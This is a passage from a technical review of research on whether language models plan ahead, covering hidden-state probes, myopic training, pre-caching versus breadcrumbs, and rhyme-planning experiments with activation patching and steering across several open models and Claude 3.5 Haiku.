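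The probes' training may explain why they did worst in the middle of the response. The training data included states from the end of the prompt and from responses cut off several tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name or the chosen option. If most of these cuts fell late in the response, the data contained few states from the middle, and the probes would do worst there even if the information never faded.

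The same cuts make some of the main scores harder to interpret. In one multiple-choice question, Sammy wants to go where the people are. The model first explained that he would go to a populated area, then chose option B, "populated areas". By the end of that explanation, the model had already given the answer in other words. If the test data included hidden states from such points, the scores overstate what the model had settled before its first word. This doesn't affect the animal result, because Hanna and Ameisen used only states from the end of the prompt.

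The models did much worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their answers or name the animal in advance. Dong and colleagues infer that the hidden states contain more information about the response than models can put into words. The comparison is uneven, though, because the probes learned from many of the models' past responses, while the models had at most a few examples.

In a summary for general readers, Dong and colleagues write that models "create secret blueprints before they start writing". They are more cautious in the paper, where they leave the question of whether the information influences the text to future work.

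### Measuring the horizon without a probe

Probe scores for different targets are not comparable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues illustrate this with a target that is always zero, which a probe predicts perfectly even though the state contains no information about it. A probe makes more errors on a harder target, even if the state contains a lot of information about it.

Their alternative is to compress the hidden states into codes that can be counted. They trained their own small models, with the GPT-3 Small architecture, on artificial tasks. For each prompt, a compression network reduced all the hidden states below the top layer to one of 256 codes. On the grammar task, this replaced about 135,000 numbers with a single code. Another network reduced the top-layer state at each later position, which determines the next token, to one of 64 codes. Both networks were trained only to reconstruct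 the hidden states from the codes as accurately as possible, not to predict anything about the output.

The researchers then counted how often each early code a occurred with each later code b, and computed the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

This measure is zero if the early code gives no information about the later one, and it grows the more the early code narrows down the later one. Its size also depends on how many codes there are, so they divided each value by the largest in the experiment and used the results only to compare positions.

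In the grammar task, the model completes strings of symbols that follow artificial rules. The early code was most informative about the next symbol, and roughly a fifth as informative about the symbol ten places later. A model more than twice as large, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid decline.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a network's connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path has two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long version. Here the early code stayed informative along the whole path. In the short version, it was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, which suggests to the researchers that the model works backward from the goal.

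The layout of the network probably contributes to this. The goal has only two neighbours, one on each correct path, while in the short version the start has at least four. Once a model has identified the goal's neighbours, only two candidates remain for the second intermediate node. But the result still makes sense as preparation, because the model can't reliably choose the first intermediate node without working out which nodes connect it to the goal. A grammar requires less of this preparation, since many different strings are acceptable and the next symbol depends mostly on the ones just before it.

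Training the models to predict several tokens at once made only a modest difference to the horizon on either task.

### Unused paths and recent states

Each network contained two correct paths and at least one decoy, a path of the same length that ended at the wrong node. For the problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how informative the early code was about the correct path the model did not write, and divided this by how informative it was about a decoy.

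| Task and training | Unused correct path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, next token only | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths, several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths, next token only | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths, several tokens at once | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt contains the connections of both kinds of path, so a model that only copied the prompt into its hidden states should retain about as much information about the decoy as about the alternative path. A ratio above 1 means that the states favour the paths that reach the goal. A model could raise the ratio without working out the whole alternative path, just by noting the goal's two neighbours, because the alternative path's last intermediate node is next to the goal and the decoy's is not. This may explain most of the effect for long paths, where the ratio is much closer to 1.

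Another experiment used an eight-layer model trained on web text to examine which earlier states are most informative about the next token. The researchers divided the prompt into blocks of 16 positions. The most recent block was the most informative in every layer, and the information declined gradually in earlier blocks but did not disappear. The top layers were more informative than the lower ones.

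They also conclude that most of the information in the recent block comes from its very last position, but their calculation doesn't support this. They wanted to measure how much information about the next token (C) the first 15 positions (A) add to the last one (B). The formula in their appendix is I(A, B; C) − I(A; C), which by the chain rule is what the last position adds to the first 15. The result, about 0.3, was much lower than the block's total, which if anything suggests that the first 15 positions contain much of the same information as the last.

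### A predictable future without a plan

The counting example from Hanna and Ameisen shows how a probe can predict output that the model hasn't computed yet. After 0, 2, 4, 6, a model can continue by adding 2 to the last number each time, so it needs to represent only the 6 and the step of 2. The fifth number ahead is 6 + 5 × 2 = 16. A probe that had learned this rule from other sequences would correctly predict 16, though the model might not compute 16 until it had written 14.

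Researchers usually keep a probe from learning the task itself by making it simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. A linear probe can't search a network for a path, so if it finds the path in a hidden state, the model must have already computed most of the path. But a simple probe is no protection when the later output is a simple function of what the hidden state already stores. For example, 6 + 5 × 2 is a weighted sum of two stored values, which a linear probe can compute itself.

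Mutual information has the same problem. If the code for "6, going up in twos" always precedes the code for 16, the measure will be high regardless of when the model computes 16.

Stories raise the same difficulty. An opening sentence about a pond makes a duck more likely to appear later than a camel. A probe could learn such associations from its training stories, while the model might apply them only when it reaches the noun. Questions also call for answers of different lengths, and math problems need different numbers of steps, so a probe could predict both using only the information about the prompt in the model's states.

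### Controls

| Why a probe might succeed without a plan | Control | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is much more common than the others | Balance the outcomes | Associations with the wording of the prompt |
| The first token reveals the attribute | Have the model explain before it answers | Clues in the first few words of the explanation |
| The prompt alone predicts the attribute | Train a classifier on the text of the prompt | Clues too subtle for that classifier |
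| The probe does the work itself | Use a linear probe | Attributes that follow from a simple sum |
| The model doesn't use the information | Replace the state and see whether the output changes | Copies of the information at other positions |

Researchers also have to keep related examples together when they split the data into training and test sets. Hidden states from the same response resemble one another, so a probe trained on some of them may do well on the others just because they are similar. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore tests each probe only on questions that were not in its training data, and Dong and colleagues kept each cut-off response in the same set as the original.

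The guessing baseline in their experiments accounts for some outcomes being more common than others, but not for what can be predicted from the prompt alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its wording or category. The hidden state improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by at most about 3 percentage points, no more than the variation between test sets, and on obscure questions the probe did 2.5 points worse. The probe was 7.4 points better than a classifier based on word frequencies at predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. This is better evidence that the probe uses information from the model and not just from the question. However, a refusal often shows in the opening words, so the probe may not have had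 to predict far ahead.

A harder test uses prompts with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time, and text classifiers 83 to 86%. On 220 misleading requests, the probes fell to 60% and the text classifiers to between 36 and 39%. However, these probes predict a property of the request rather than of the later output. The same design would suit the stories, using openings that mention a pond but lead the model to write about a fox. Researchers who probe for rhymes use ordinary text as a comparable control.

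### Replacing the state that the probe reads

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, then replaced the first prompt's hidden states at the last position, in every layer, with those from the second. The first word of the continuation then always matched the one the second prompt had led to. If the last position determined the animal, the animal should have matched too.

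It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal stayed. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models plan in this task at all, because the words before the animal are usually generic. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darted into the garage, but the sentence would also work with a cat.

The results by layer suggest the same thing. On Llama-3-8B, the probes scored about equally well in every layer except the first. Hidden states in the lowest layers have gone through very little processing, so a probe that succeeds there is more likely to be detecting traces of the opening sentence than a decision about the animal.

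The experiment replaced the state at only one position, though. The model could still read the opening sentence and anything it had computed at the other positions of the prompt, so it may have chosen the animal before the first word and stored the choice elsewhere. The result does show that, for most of these stories, the state from which the probe reads the animal does not by itself determine the animal.

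### What remains for each attribute

No one has compared the predictions of length and reasoning steps with predictions made from the prompt's text alone, so those results show only that the hidden state contains information about how much writing or reasoning the question calls for. Predicting correctness is weaker evidence of a plan, because features of the question predicted it almost as well as the hidden state did in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. For animals, the hidden state contains the information, but the model seems to make little use of it at the position where the probe finds it.

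The multiple-choice answers are more promising. The five options were equally common as answers, and a simple classifier can learn little about the right letter from a question's wording. A small probe is also unlikely to learn enough general knowledge from its training examples to answer new questions itself. If the probe can predict the letter from the model's states at the end of the prompt alone, the model has probably worked out a likely answer before it starts the explanation. To confirm this, researchers would have to leave out the states from cut-off explanations and then replace the remaining states to see whether the final choice changes.

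## Does training make models compute things they need only later?

Probes for future output suggest that a language model's hidden states contain information about tokens further ahead, even though training scores each position only on how well the model predicts the next token. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that helps only with later predictions. Under *breadcrumbs*, hidden states help with later predictions only because the features used for the current prediction are also useful later. For example, the representation that leads the model to write "New" in "New York" can also help it write "York".

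### How a later prediction changes an earlier computation

Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the loss at position j, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights θ to lower the sum of these losses, using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the sum.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To see where each part of the gradient comes from, suppose that every position i had its own copy, θ<sub>i</sub>. Position 3 reads the states at positions 1 and 2, so its loss depends on all three copies. For a text with three positions, the gradient has six terms:

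| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | ∂ℓ<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> | ∂ℓ<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> | ∂ℓ<sub>3</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> |
| Weights at position 2 | 0 | ∂ℓ<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> | ∂ℓ<sub>3</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∂ℓ<sub>3</sub>/∂θ<sub>3</sub> |

The zeros appear because a position can't attend to later positions. Since the copies are the same weights, training adds up all the terms. The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. An off-diagonal term such as ∂ℓ<sub>3</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> trains position 1 to compute whatever would help the prediction at position 3. Only the off-diagonal terms encourage pre-caching, because the diagonal terms don't measure effects on later predictions.

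*Myopic training* removes the off-diagonal terms. The model still reads earlier states when it makes a prediction, but the training program treats those states as fixed numbers. The loss at position 3 can then improve how position 3 reads and uses the earlier states, but not what the earlier positions compute. A myopic model can follow breadcrumbs, but it has no incentive to pre-cache. The *myopia gap* measures what this costs:

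myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of any model with the same architecture

Researchers train the same architecture with and without myopic training and compare the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a myopic solution, but the proof assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which real networks don't have. Some of any measured gap could therefore come from myopic training failing to find the best myopic model.

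### A sine that is useless now and needed later

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x<sub>n</sub> and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the model has to output x<sub>n</sub>. If it is on, the model has to output

sin(10x<sub>n−1</sub>) + sin(10x<sub>n−2</sub>) + … + sin(10x<sub>n−10</sub>)

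The models don't need the sine of 10x<sub>n</sub> at position n, but they may need it at any of the next ten positions. They had only two layers. With pre-caching, they can compute one sine at each position in the first layer, then add up ten of them in the second layer at a position where they need the sum. Without pre-caching, they have to compute all ten sines at once at that position, from the raw numbers.

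The losses in the table measure numerical error and are divided by p to make the columns comparable. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Myopic models did little better than always answering zero. Ordinary training made the model compute sines even at p = 0.01 (the first column), where the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

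Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary models computed the sine early. After the first layer, the state at position n contained the sine of the number at that position but not the sines of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, since x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

### Multiplication with extra zeros

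Wu and colleagues next trained models from scratch on multiplication, using the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Both kinds of training worked on short numbers and failed on the longest, but ordinary training did much better on lengths in between. The ordinary model solved 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, and the myopic model solved 26%.

They also tested whether models learn to use filler. The models multiplied numbers of up to five digits, written backwards and padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Because the zeros come after the digits, a model could use those positions to work on the product. The longer padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, which reached 99% on problems with two five-digit numbers. It lowered the myopic model's accuracy on these problems from 39% to 5%.

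This fits the idea that models learn to compute during filler only if training includes the off-diagonal terms, since predicting another zero requires no multiplication. It doesn't explain why the myopic model got worse, because a model that ignored the zeros should have done equally well at both lengths. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

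### How much pre-caching ordinary text requires

Both tasks make it unusually useful for a model to compute things in advance. To measure pre-caching in ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present prediction, reading past states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
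| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provide about 94% of the benefit. On longer texts from books, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the beginning, where there is little earlier text to use and all its computation can go to predicting the next token, but it soon did worse.

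The gap could be small even if the ordinary model lost a lot of accuracy on the present token, as long as it gained slightly more on later ones. The third row tests this, using a model that reads the ordinary model's past states but is trained only to predict its own next token. Its loss is just 0.02 lower, so the ordinary model was apparently giving up very little accuracy on the present token.

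Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with size. But they started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so this experiment measures how well a model adapts when the incentive to pre-cache is removed. A model trained without that incentive from the start might perform differently.

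These are small, older models. DeepSeek V3, which benefits from filler, has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the test. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range preparation. If the trend with size continues, current models pre-cache more than GPT-2 does, but we can't tell from these results how much more.

The size of the gap also depends on the experiment. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times the one in GPT-2, although their models are much smaller. One likely reason is that their myopic training is stricter. As they describe it, it also stops later losses from adjusting the keys and values of earlier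 positions, so the model has less opportunity to learn to read breadcrumbs. The data and the length of training also differed.

### Do the two jobs compete?

A model might do better with separate states for its present prediction and later ones than with one state that serves both. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* with models of 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a special token after every ordinary token and had the model make its predictions there. Only nearby later positions could read the states at special tokens, but all later positions could read those at ordinary tokens. This let the states at ordinary tokens specialize in preparing for later predictions.

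The separated models had a lower loss than standard ones at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest and 0.068 for the largest. But the special tokens also give the model an extra step before each prediction, much like pause tokens. Monea and colleagues therefore trained control models that had the extra step but used the same states for prediction and long-term storage. The separated models beat these controls by only about 0.02 at every size. Prediction and storage do seem to compete, but the benefit grows with size mostly because of the extra step. Most of these results come from one training run per model, though the differences held up when the researchers repeated one size with three random seeds.

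In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looked for computation that prepares for later tokens in a trained model about the size of GPT-2 small. For each prediction, Oskin identified the few dozen components, out of 46,080, that contributed most to it, and removed all the others at that position. This worsened the predictions of later tokens about as much as keeping the same number of randomly chosen components did, even 512 tokens later. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly preparing for later tokens.

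I don't think this comparison supports the conclusion. Both versions remove about 99.9% of the components at the position, so they should harm later tokens about equally, as they did, even if the removed components prepare for those tokens. A better argument is that a linear map that is the same for every text accounts for about 74% of what a typical layer adds to the hidden state. Much of a layer's work may therefore be routine maintenance of the state rather than new computation for the current token or later ones.

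### Features that nobody needs yet

Rofin and colleagues point out that a feature that doesn't help with the next token may result from what they call circuit sharing rather than from pre-caching. Myopic training doesn't prevent circuit sharing, because the model still uses the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at position 30 may therefore also appear at position 5, even if no later position reads it there.

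To find out where a feature comes from, they train a small model twice from the same starting point with the same data. The first run shows what the finished feature looks like. In the second, they split each weight update into three parts, which come from the immediate prediction, later predictions that use the state in question, and circuit sharing. They then measure how far each part moves the model toward the finished feature.

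They applied this to a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the colours of some pieces don't affect which moves are legal, so the model doesn't need those colours for its next prediction. It represented them anyway, though less accurately than the relevant ones. The immediate prediction contributed nothing measurable to these features. Later predictions contributed a little and circuit sharing apparently contributed more, but this result comes from a single trained model.

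In the models trained on children's stories, grammatical features such as parts of speech came mainly from the immediate prediction. Information about how far the story had progressed came more from pre-caching, at least in the middle layers.

Another task in the paper shows when a model needs pre-caching. The model sees ten random tokens and then has to name the token that most often followed "A". One attention layer can mark the tokens that come after an "A", and the next can count the marked ones. The marks are useless until the model has to answer. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. When the models only had to name the most frequent token, which needs no marks, both kinds were right every time.

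### Pre-cached features in Gemma 2

Training a large model twice is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different method for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They took 14,565 features from one layer and found texts in which each was strongly active. They then removed the feature at its most active position, i, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If d<sub>j</sub> is the change in the prediction of the token at position j, then

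Q = (d<sub>i+2</sub> + d<sub>i+3</sub> + …) / d<sub>i+1</sub>

The sum covers a window of about ten tokens. Q is low for a feature that mostly affects the next token and high for one that mostly affects later tokens. It was 0.011 for a feature for the article "An" and about 13,700 for a feature for class and method definitions in program code. A ratio that large mainly means that removing the feature hardly changed the next token. Features related to code and formal structure were especially common at both extremes.

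The researchers then tested whether high-Q features are the ones that make future tokens predictable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state, and identified the directions in that state that the maps relied on most. If pre-caching explains why these predictions succeed, high-Q features should lie close to those directions. However, Q was negatively correlated with closeness to those directions, no matter how far ahead the maps predicted. Features that mainly serve later tokens tended to contribute less to predicting them than features that serve the present token.

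The sine task helps explain this odd result. The model needs each stored sine to compute the later sum, but each sine accounts for only a tenth of the sum's variation because the other nine numbers are independent of it. A probe trying to predict the later output from one state would find very little, even though the model depends on what is stored there. The opposite happens with "New York", where "York" is easy to predict without any pre-caching.

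A linear map can miss a pre-cached feature because it finds only information that predicts a later token by itself, and the feature may be useful only in combination with later text. For example, a feature that marks the start of a definition in program code could help the model close the definition correctly much later without predicting any of the next few tokens.

Rofin and colleagues consider the negative correlation strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that breadcrumbs explain most of what linear probes find about the next few tokens in this model, but weaker evidence about how much the model pre-caches, because the same experiment found many features that mainly affect later tokens. Q also measures how the trained model uses a feature, which may not be why the feature developed during training.

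### Preparing without deciding

A model can prepare useful features without having settled what it will say, so pre-caching is not necessarily planning, though it is sometimes taken for it. In the sine task, the model stores sin(10x<sub>n</sub>) before it has the information to tell whether any later position will require a sum, or which other numbers the sum will include. One term is ready but the sum is still undetermined, so production is not staged with respect to the sum. Likewise, a model that tracks how far a story has progressed can be ready to end it without having chosen an ending.

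Breadcrumbs, on the other hand, can settle content early. If the model represents New York in order to write "New", and the next pass simply reads "York" from that representation, production is staged with respect to "York". This can happen even though the model prepared nothing for later use, so a myopic model could do it too.

In the carrot couplet, the loss on the rhyme word sends a training signal back to the line break, so training can lead a model to prepare for the rhyme there. The model might prepare only the sound the last word needs, or it might prepare a handful of words with that sound and choose between them once it has written most of the line. Causal tests on rhymes can distinguish these cases, but the myopia gap can't if both kinds of preparation lower the loss by the same amount.

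## Do models use what they have prepared, or work it out again when needed?

Couplets suit this question because the first line determines the sound of a word that the model won't write until the end of the second. When Ma and Rui had models complete 1,200 couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. The words in between rarely force a particular ending, so the model must get the sound from either the first line or something it prepared along the way. Researchers can change that sound and keep the meaning almost the same, for example by replacing "fright" with "fear" in "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They can also check rhymes automatically with a pronouncing dictionary.

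Preparing can also help a model. As Anthropic explains in a plain-language account of the carrot couplet, the second line must both rhyme and make sense. If a model doesn't account for the rhyme until the last word, there may be no word that does both.

### A planned word at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues used their substitute network to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a line with the rhyme "rabbit". An important part of the path ran through the line break before that line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at that point.

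To check this in the model itself, they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which departs from the original line at the fourth word. They also traced what led the model to write "like" in the original line, and found that the "rabbit" features had activated features that are typically active before comparisons. The planned word therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

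When they steered from these words toward "green" at one token at a time, the last word changed only when they steered at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" but leads naturally to "green".

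Injecting a word shows that activity at the line break can control the line, but not that it normally does. Suppression is better evidence of normal use, because it acts on features the model activated itself. But Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which can push the model away from the word rather than just remove the feature's effect. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

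### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so other researchers looked for planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen began with a case that requires looking only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". If the model plans this, it first prepares the noun, which is the forward part of planning, and then chooses "an" to suit it, which is the backward part.

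They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an".

| Model size (parameters) | Correct when the answer needs "a" | Correct when the answer needs "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Over 80% | Never |
| 4 and 8 billion | Over 80% | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% |

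Being unable to find the next content word doesn't fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a similar task, some dogs leave a group and the model has to write how many there are now. The smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features at the word "is" that promote the coming noun or respond mostly to texts containing it. Removing these features where the model had chosen the right article made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where it had chosen the wrong article made the correct "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

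Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because "a" is far more common and a model can write it by default. The mid-sized models seem to have the same mechanism as the largest but to use it unreliably. Far fewer of the noun features were active when these models got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

The "accountant" feature must influence the choice of "an" largely through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an", and not just through a direct association between two words that often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features but held all other features constant, the effect was much weaker. They also argue that the model isn't treating "an accountant" as one long word, because the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less plausible as a stored phrase.

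Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, some with only 1 billion parameters. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". When they steered the state at a single token near the end of the question from one noun toward the other, the models wrote both the new noun and its article more often. This is consistent with the Qwen-3 results because Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in the proportion of articles, which can occur even in a model that often chooses the wrong one.

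They also tested whether the later word just follows from the earlier one. Gemma 3 27B read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to complete an answer starting "Now there". Steering toward the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number directly, not just through the verb. However, steering worked unusually well on this prompt. Across all the test prompts with the answer 3, it produced "1" only 9% of the time.

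### Where the model reads the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B completed a couplet, following "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, from which the model retrieved the sound "-ayed". The sound features then stayed active until the model wrote "laid". In this account, the model looks up the sound when it needs it instead of preparing a rhyme before it starts the line.

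Ma and Rui's results for 14 models from three families suggest that this is common. In the largest model of each family, their probes for the rhyme word did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, there was no reliable difference. In Gemma-3, the probes did better at the line break at every model size, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

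As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. These probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on how common each token is, so hidden states don't routinely reveal words that far ahead. But ordinary text rarely constrains a word eight tokens in advance, so this control can't show whether the couplet probes detect a chosen word or only the sound it has to match.

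To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced hidden states from one line with those from the other and sampled the second line 20 times per pair. The table gives the share of second lines that ended on the other line's rhyme sound when Ma and Rui replaced the states in every layer at one position.

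| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, replacing the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. So in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but the model does not use this prepared information and goes back to the rhyme word itself. Gemma-3-27B is the only model in which the line break controls the ending.

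### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui then replaced the state in one layer at a time. In the lower layers of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, and replacing it at the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the state at the line break worked best at layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme at a rate of 0.63. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.48 to 0.78, because there were only five pairs of lines, with individual rates ranging from 0.40 to 0.90.

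Ma and Rui call this reversal a handoff. In layers 28 and 30, the model copies the sound of the last word to the line break, and later positions read it from there. If a researcher changes the last word below those layers, the model copies the new sound. Changing the last word above them is too late, because the line break already holds the old sound. Changing the line break below those layers also fails, because the model then copies in the original sound from the last word.

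Attention consists of many *heads*, which read earlier positions in parallel, each with its own attention weights. In Gemma-3-27B, three heads at the line break gave at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. Replacing the output of these three heads had almost no effect on the rhyme, but also replacing the output of the two heads with the next most attention on that word produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines. A stricter test changed only what the five heads read from that word. It produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Intervening on randomly chosen heads or on the multilayer perceptrons at the line break had no effect.

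Steering showed the same pattern with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts. Steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

These experiments insert a foreign state at the line break, so the model might rely on that position only when its state has been altered. Replacing the last word above layer 30 avoids this problem because it leaves the line break untouched and changes only what later positions can read from that word. In Gemma-3-27B, this affected the rhyme much less than a change in the lower layers did, as expected if the model normally reads the sound from the line break.

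Maar and colleagues studied the same question in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the last word of the first line, the line break after it, or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but rhymed badly when they blocked both. The line break therefore contains enough information for a rhyme, but the model can also rhyme without it by using the original word. Together, the two studies suggest that Gemma 3 27B normally uses the copy at the line break and uses the first line as a backup.

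### A sound or a particular word?

In Ma and Rui's experiment, any word with the new sound counts as a success, so after a switch from "fright" to "fear", the model could end its line with "appear" or "near". The results show that Gemma-3-27B settles the sound at the line break, but it may choose the word much later. The first line already determines the sound, so the five heads only need to pass it on. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found and changed features for particular words.

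Maar and colleagues tried to steer open models toward one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". They steered at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that only larger models plan specific words. The evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from one prompt and they computed the steering directions from a handful of first lines. First lines that strongly suggest "night" may also differ in theme from those that suggest "light", so steering could have transferred the theme.

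In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a specific rhyme word before the model writes it, but only in a small minority of couplets. These features often appeared just before stock phrases such as "in the night". When the researchers activated them during simple children's stories, the models often wrote the promoted word. The larger models were also more likely to write a phrase that led up to it, such as "had a recurring dream". In these cases, the models planned for a particular word only a few words ahead, rather than a whole line ahead.

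A smaller model showed no planning for the carrot couplet itself. Nainani and colleagues gave the first line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched for features that pointed to "habit" in advance and also affected the words before it, and found none. The "habit" features mattered only at the last step, where features for sounds like "et" apparently combined with features for compulsion, an idea that fits both "had to grab" and "habit". The search covered a single couplet, and it included only features that together reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction, so it could have missed a plan elsewhere in the model.

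### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen also tested backward planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line on the new sound up to about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model normally produces an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time. The steering also changed the words in the middle of the second line.

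If the earlier words in a steered line prepare for the new rhyme, they should make the model more likely to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model finish both kinds. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so the changes steering made to the earlier words apparently didn't help.

This seems to conflict with the test by Maar and colleagues, in which all 23 models, including Qwen3 models, found the right sound more often than chance without seeing the first line. A shared theme could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" may set a dark scene, and a second line about darkness may suggest "light" even to a model that ignores rhyme. But Maar and colleagues repeated the test with second lines they had steered toward a different sound. The models found the new sound nearly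 as often as they found the right sound for ordinary lines, even though the first lines had been written for another rhyme, so theme is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

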